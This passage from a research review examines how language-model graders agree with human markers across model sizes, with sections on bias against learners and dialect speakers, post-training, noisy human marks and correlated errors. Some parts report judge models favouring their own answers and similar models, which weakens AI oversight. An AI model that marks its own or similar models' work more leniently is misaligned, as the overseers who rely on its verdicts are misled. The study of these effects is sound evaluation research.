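A grader counts as "human-like" if it scores between −1 and 1, meaning that its agreement with the experts is within one standard deviation of the experts' agreement with one another. Of the 36 graders, 23 met this standard. Another four scored above 1, which Han and colleagues call "super-consistent".

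The boundary between these classes is unreliable. Three experts form only three pairs, which is very little data for a standard deviation. The human figures also seem to vary with the grader in the group, although the published formula suggests that they should stay the same. Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.753, while Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B did not with 0.754. If the limits were −1.5 and 1.5, all four super-consistent graders would count as human-like.

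As with the noisy essay marks, a grader can agree with experts more than they agree with one another without judging better. Suppose three experts mark answers right or wrong, and each makes independent mistakes on 10% of them. Two experts will agree on 82% of answers. A grader that never makes a mistake will agree with each expert on 90%, but a grader that always matches the experts' majority will agree with each on 91%, despite being wrong on nearly 3% of answers. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their super-consistent graders may be more reliable than individual experts or may be missing subtleties that experts legitimately disagree about.

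Mixtral 8x22B, the most consistent grader, also wrote some of the answers, as did the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The published results don't separate marks for a grader's own answers from marks for other answers, so self-preference may have affected some of these figures.

Han and colleagues concluded that size does not determine how well a model grades. This is true across the whole list of models, where one with 34 billion parameters ranks above one with 405 billion, but the pattern is more regular within model families.

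| Model family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 12, 27 | 0.560, 0.686, 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 32, 72 | 0.532, 0.753, 0.785 |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 0.699, 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70, 405 | 0.730, 0.798, 0.790 |
| GPT-OSS | 20, 120 | 0.765, 0.756 |
| Llama 4 | Scout, Maverick | 0.768, 0.712 |

In the four families that include a model of 8 billion parameters or fewer, agreement rose with each increase in size up to about 70 billion. Agreement was nearly the same across the GPT-OSS models, and the larger Llama 4 model did clearly worse than the smaller one. The three Llama 3.1 models ranked in the same order as on essays, with the 70-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of the largest. Results on part of the collection can look different, as with the 200 answers on which the largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest.

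### Marks for different groups of students

An average can also hide differences between groups of students. A larger model might agree better with teachers overall and still mark one group too harshly. No published study appears to test this by comparing how two sizes of one model family mark language learners, students of different races or writers of different dialects.

None of the available marking studies examines model size. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 mark 541 essays by American third- and fourth-graders. All three agreed less with the human marks on essays by English learners. For GPT-4o, QWK was 0.67 for learners and 0.74 for other pupils. Among pupils with the same human mark, being a learner explained only an additional 1% to 2% of the variation in the gap between model and human marks.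 Because the study used only one model from each company, it can't show whether a larger one would be fairer.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used one fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, to mark 12,100 English test essays by speakers of eleven languages. Among essays that human raters had put in the same band (low, medium or high), the model gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian ones. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in essay quality. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the top band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays in the middle band may also have been better on average. The public data give only these broad bands, so this can't be checked.

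Evidence on race is just as limited. In a small demonstration in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, ChatGPT marked the same child's story twice, giving it 1 out of 2 when the prompt described the writer as White and 0 when it described the writer as Black. A single pair of marks could differ by chance. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) covers eight models and reports mostly small differences in scoring error by race and age, reaching about 5% for two types of essay.

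The closest evidence on size concerns attitudes to dialect speakers. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse. Each model read a passage in dialect and the same passage in standard German, then chose which writer suited adjectives such as "educated" or which one to send to a careers stall for psychiatrists. Every model was biased against dialect writers, and the larger model in a family tended to be more biased.

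That pattern may not be general. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports no consistent relationship between parameter count and bias against a Dutch variety spoken by young people of several ethnic backgrounds. However, two of the strongest commercial models had the largest bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. Such judgements could influence a mark for style, but a scoring guide might limit their effect.

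Existing data could provide a more direct test. Kucia and colleagues had three sizes of Llama 3.1 mark the ASAP 2.0 essays, which come with information about the pupils. Comparing the models' errors by group would show whether the 70-billion-parameter model's better agreement with human graders holds for every group of pupils.

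## Why more parameters help in some cases and not in others

This table lists the results for the main size series, from the smallest model to the largest. The measures differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Family and sizes | Task | Agreement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2: XS, S, L | Better of two summaries | 62.7%, 73.8%, 78.0% | Same position chosen in both orders: 56%, 21%, 18% |
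| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | Medical interviews | ICC below 0.20, then 0.41 to 0.57 | Leniency: 0.57, 0.18 of a point |
| Llama 3.1: 8, 70, 405 billion | ASAP 2.0 essays, full rubric | QWK 0.463, 0.601, 0.592 | Offset: −0.44, −0.05, −0.34 of a point |
| Qwen3: 1.7, 32 billion | LLMBar pairs | 46.3%, 67.8% | Verdict changed after swap: 32.0% for the smallest, no figure for the largest |
| Qwen3: 1.7, 32 billion | PandaLM pairs | 77.9%, 76.9% | Not measured |
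| Qwen3: 8, 14, 32 billion | Factuality, instruction reworded | Not measured | Loss from rewording: 0.060, 0.042, 0.044 |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | Portuguese essays | Correlation 0.52, 0.51, 0.55 | Offset: −137, −56, −127 of 1,000 points |
| Nova: Lite, Pro | Portuguese essays | Correlation 0.47, 0.51 | Offset: −148, −63 of 1,000 points |
| Qwen2.5: 3, 72 billion | Own answer against a rival's | 54%, 92% right (mathematics) | Extra support for own wrong answer: 2.8, 19.3 points (multiple choice) |
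| Qwen3.5: 4, 27, 397 billion | Human-labelled pairs | 57%, 66%, 63% | No comparable figures |

The largest model agrees best in six of the nine rows that have agreement figures. As size increases, bias shrinks in PaLM 2, GPT-4o and Nova, shrinks and then grows in Llama 3.1 and Claude, and grows in Qwen2.5. A single cause seems unlikely to produce all of these patterns. Several causes are plausible, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

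### A minimum of competence

A grader has to understand the prompt, use the scale the right way round and answer in the required form before its judgement can matter. Very small models often fail at this, so the first increases in size can bring large gains even if judgement doesn't improve.

Suppose a model really compares the two answers on a share *c* of pairs, gets 80% of those right and guesses on the rest (the numbers are invented). Its accuracy is

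accuracy = 0.8 × *c* + 0.5 × (1 − *c*)

If *c* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 56% to 77%. Raising *c* from 0.9 to 1 adds only 3 points because there are few pairs left on which the model fails to do the task.

*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) gives an example of such a failure. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rated toxicity using a standard rubric, its agreement with three human annotators was −0.539 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the model had partly reversed the scale, confusing which end meant "toxic". Reversing its ratings raised alpha to 0.391, and more detailed annotation guidelines apparently raised it to 0.644.

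The best-measured explanation is that more parameters help when the smaller model cannot yet do the task. The smallest PaLM 2 model was less consistent than a coin toss when the order of the answers was swapped, and the smallest Qwen2.5 models did worse than always picking the longer answer. In the Qwen3 series, Yang and colleagues found statistically significant differences, after correction, only between the 1.7-billion-parameter model and larger ones. Among models that can already do the task, the choice of grader may matter little. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had language models grade texts against written criteria, and switching between graders of 12 to 27 billion parameters changed its main results by a few hundredths at most.

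A lack of competence can't explain why agreement falls at the largest sizes in some series, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5. A 70-billion-parameter model that marks essays sensibly is well above the minimum competence the task requires, and a model nearly six times larger presumably is too.

### The marking standard

How strictly a group of teachers marks is a convention. Two schools might give the same essay a 3 and a 4, each consistently and for good reasons. No amount of skill at reading the essay would tell a grader which school it was working for. A simple way to write this is

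mark = quality as the grader reads it + the grader's offset

A larger model may read quality more accurately and still have the wrong offset.

Good measurements show that how well a grader ranks essays is separate from how strictly it marks them. The graders that Sunkavalli tested on the Portuguese essays ranked them about equally well, but differences in strictness accounted for 16.7% of all the variation in marks, second only to differences between the essays themselves. Sunkavalli also measured strictness against the graders' own average, in case the human marks were a poor standard, and found the same order of graders and the same gap between the harshest and the mildest. Strictness rather than ranking probably also put the largest Llama 3.1 model second on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric.

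Yet bias did shrink with size for GPT-4o and Nova, so scoring convention is probably not its only source. Bias can also come from how a grader scores answers it is uncertain about. The trivia graders tested by Thakur and colleagues tended to mark such answers "correct", and the larger Llama 3.1 model was less lenient mainly because it was uncertain less often. This kind of bias should shrink as competence grows, but bias that comes from a different standard for what deserves a 4 doesn't have to.

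If the essay doesn't contain the grading standard, putting it in the prompt should help more than adding parameters. The toxicity ratings fit this, since Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters apparently went from −0.398 to 0.757 when given the annotation guidelines. A written standard doesn't always work, though. With the full rubric, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average came close to the human one on ASAP 2.0, but the model was still about a point too harsh on grammar in ELLIPSE. When a rubric uses a description such as "some errors", a marker still has to decide how many errors that is.

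A model also has to be able to use the grading standard it is given. When Olivos and colleagues added template answers to their sociology prompt, GPT-4o's average score came close to the instructors', while GPT-4o mini stayed too generous. Measurements therefore show that a model can agree with human graders on ranking but not on strictness. It is still a conjecture that the larger models' offsets fail to shrink because the models lack local standards.

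### What post-training changes

Post-training can differ between sizes of one family, as it does in Qwen3. If post-training strongly affects the marks a model gives, some apparent effects of size could come from these differences.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues compared a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version. The base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a self-preference score of 25.6 points, and the instruction-tuned version had 0.2. Post-training may not explain all of this improvement, because the base model needed two worked examples in its prompt and the tuned model had none. Each model also seems to have judged its own answers against the other's, and the base model's answers were generally worse, so guessing alone could have raised the base model's score.

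*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports the same difficulty. Its base models could not grade against a rubric at all, so the gap between them and the tuned models could reflect both learning to grade and anything else the tuned models learned in post-training. The researchers therefore did not interpret the gap as an effect of post-training on judgement.

Comparing different kinds of post-training avoids the problem, because every model can do the task. Chen and colleagues tested the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and two versions trained to reason. Against the same Llama opponent, their self-preference scores were 2.6, 4.8 and 0.6 points, respectively. The researchers also trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same set of conversations. When each model compared its own answers with the other's,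 the scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had tuned separately. With 500 requests, 5 points is only 25 verdicts, and shared training may have lowered the scores by making the two models' answers more alike. Still, the differences are as large as some of those attributed to size.

Zhou and colleagues studied successive training stages of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 grader. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate a teacher model's written judgements. It learned the format and a way of reasoning, but its sensitivity to misleading features, such as a confident tone, barely fell. The second stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, produced most of the improvement, but it helped less without the first stage. This is direct evidence that post-training can change a grader's biases without changing its size,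 although these stages were designed for grading, unlike a developer's usual post-training.

General post-training may even make models less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predicted 25.9 million responses by about 208,000 participants in psychological experiments. Instruction-tuned models predicted the responses slightly worse than their base models, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models by 0.14. The gap appeared across sizes and model families. It also grew between generations of Qwen:

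| Generation | Loss of fit after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models kept improving from one generation to the next. Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers, which would make their predictions worse when people's answers vary, but Binz and colleagues found that this could not be the whole explanation. They also tested a model fine-tuned on some of the human experiments, and it predicted people better on new tasks (by 0.28). Whether post-training makes predictions worse therefore seems to depend on what it rewards.

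*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to marking an essay than pressing a key in a psychology experiment is. Models predicted what share of human annotators would call a post hateful, find an emotion in it or prefer a chatbot's answer. The study compared models tuned on human preferences with models that shared the same base but had been trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. On items that divided the annotators, the models trained on checkable answers predicted the split better in only 18% of comparisons.

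In a hand-checked sample of cases where two of the models diverged, the model trained on checkable answers mostly treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the other took annotators' different backgrounds into account. This difference could matter for essay marking, where human raters often forgive things they should penalise under the scoring guide.

Measurements show that post-training can change a model's scoring bias without changing its size. Post-training may have made the largest Llama 3.1 model harsher or the middle Claude model more lenient, but this is conjecture because neither Meta nor Anthropic has released the versions needed to test it.

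### Noisy human marks

Even a perfect grader can't agree perfectly with an unreliable human. To see how much is possible, treat each human mark as the sum of two parts:

mark = true quality + error

"True quality" here means the average mark that a very large number of comparable raters would give. The errors average zero and have no connection with quality. The *reliability* of the marks, written ρ, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality:

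ρ = variance of true quality / variance of marks

Now suppose a grader knows the true quality of every essay. The covariance between its marks and the human marks is just the variance of true quality, because the human errors are unrelated to it. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = variance of true quality / (spread of true quality × spread of marks) = √ρ

With a reliability of 0.65, the perfect grader correlates with the human marks at √0.65, or about 0.81.

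For two human raters with the same reliability and unrelated errors, the covariance is again the variance of true quality, but both sets of marks contain errors. Dividing the covariance by the full variance of the marks gives a correlation of ρ, or 0.65. A grader can therefore exceed the "human ceiling" by agreeing with a human much better than a second human does.

Under these assumptions, a grader that correlates with a human rater above 0.65 predicts the average rater better than one rater can, but it may not be a better judge of quality. If raters share a bad habit, that habit counts as part of "true quality". Suppose genuine quality accounts for 50% of the variance of human marks, a shared fondness for long essays for 15% and individual error for the remaining 35%, with all three uncorrelated. Two raters still correlate at 0.65. A grader that measures only genuine quality correlates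 with a rater at √0.50, or 0.71. A grader that also copies the fondness for length reaches 0.81, even though it is a worse judge of quality.

Noise in the human marks also affects the other measures. The perfect grader's marks lack the human errors, so their spread is only 0.81 times that of the human marks. The grader would appear to compress the spread, and its QWK would be (2 × 0.65) / (1 + 0.65), or 0.79, even with the right average. Some of the compression seen in language models may therefore be due to the absence of human errors in their marks.

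If a grader's scores correlate with true quality at *g*, they correlate with human marks at *g* × √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the human marks. Suppose a larger model raises *g* from 0.80 to 0.90. With a reliability of 0.65, the observed correlation rises from 0.64 to 0.73. With a reliability of 0.30, it rises only from 0.44 to 0.49, a difference that could easily go undetected in a small sample. Noise in the human marks therefore makes the benefit of size look smaller, but if that noise is unrelated to the models' errors, it doesn't by itself reverse the order of two models on a large sample.

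The limit that human disagreement places on measured agreement follows from arithmetic, but whether it hid a gain from model size in a given experiment is usually a conjecture. It may have hidden one on the 200 technical answers from Judge's Verdict, where the experts often disagreed. It is a poor explanation for the PandaLM results, because the annotators agreed almost perfectly and larger Qwen3 models still did no better.

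Size may also help less when people disagree. Ni and colleagues correlated performance with the logarithm of parameter count in 30 settings, using models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Larger models were better at predicting the majority label in 26 settings, but better at predicting how annotators split on divisive items in only 17. The models came from different families, so differences other than size may have affected these results. Still, scoring against an average or majority label may make larger models look more human-like than they are.

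### Errors that large models share

Some comparisons avoid the noise in human grades by using other models' verdicts as the reference, but if the models make the same mistakes, those mistakes count as agreement.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

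More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. For the first leaderboard, the published regression implies that two models would choose the same wrong answer 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation below average accuracy, and 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation above it.

The simple rate of agreement between two models rises with accuracy anyway, because both choose the right answer more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA:

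CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 41%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 60%, their CAPA is (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce.

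Goel and colleagues used a metric called CAPA to measure how much models' errors overlap. Across 130 models, CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy, and it rose more steeply for instruction-tuned models than for base models. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. Developers may use similar tuning data, which would make post-training a source of shared errors as well as of individual bias.

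Newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

These results come from questions with a correct answer. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, which is closer to marking essays. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating to get its error, then correlated the errors between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, and it was higher for more accurate models.

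But human noise could produce much of this pattern. Both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so a mistake by the human appears in both. If the human's and the models' own errors are all unrelated and each has a variance of 0.35, the two models' measured errors will correlate at 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35), or 0.50. If both models improve until their own error variance is 0.15, while the human's stays at 0.35, the correlation rises to 0.70 even though the models' own errors are still unrelated. The multiple-choice results are safer evidence, provided the answer key is right.

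Shared errors make agreement a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose two graders are each right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those. If they are both wrong on 15% of pairs and each is wrong alone on another 5%, they agree on 90% but are right on only 83% of those. Someone who sees only the verdicts would probably trust the graders in the second case more.

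The same effect can bias a comparison of sizes. If the reference is a vote of large models, a larger grader may match it better partly because it makes the same mistakes as those models. Goel and colleagues found that graders also favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters accepted 71% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter model in its own family and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51% against 41%.

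However, this favouritism did not grow with size. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the grader's scores was 0.60 for Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.65 at 8 billion to 0.45 at 70 billion, and for Gemma 2 it was 0.65 at both 9 and 27 billion. Larger models may therefore share more errors even though their marks depend less on similarity. These results don't explain why a larger model would agree less with people, but they are a reason to distrust size comparisons that have no human marks.

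### An experiment that would isolate size

Researchers would have to train their own models to separate these causes, in at least four sizes, from one that can barely follow the prompt to one that follows it easily. All the models would need the same training text and the same post-training, and the small ones could not be trained to imitate the large ones. Each size would also need several training runs, because two runs can differ by chance and marking more essays would not reveal that.

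Every model would then mark every text several times at the same numerical precision, as in Sunkavalli's audit. Unlike that audit, the study would include a base version and two versions with different post-training at each size. Some texts should have a correct answer and others should not, and half the prompts should include examples marked by the local raters.

Several people would mark each text independently. If one rater has a reliability of 0.65, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is

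*k* × 0.65 / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.65)

Averaging the marks of four raters gives a reliability of 0.88, which raises the highest correlation a perfect grader could reach from 0.81 to 0.94. The researchers should also keep the separate marks, since an average hides disagreement, and should report correlation, the difference in average marks and the spread of marks separately alongside QWK.

Each explanation predicts a different result:

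| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Minimum competence | Large gains only among the smallest models, mostly where they misread the task or format |
| Marking standard | Better ranking with size but no steady change in offset, until the prompt includes locally marked examples |
| Post-training | A different order of severity among the sizes after each kind of post-training |
| Noisy human marks | Larger differences between sizes as more raters enter the average |
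| Shared errors | A greater benefit from size when other models supply the reference than when people do |

According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), the open OLMo models are available at four stages of training and in two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Having both sizes mark the same essays at all four stages would be a simple first test of whether size or post-training changes the marks more, although a less than twofold difference in size may be too small to reveal much about the effect of size.
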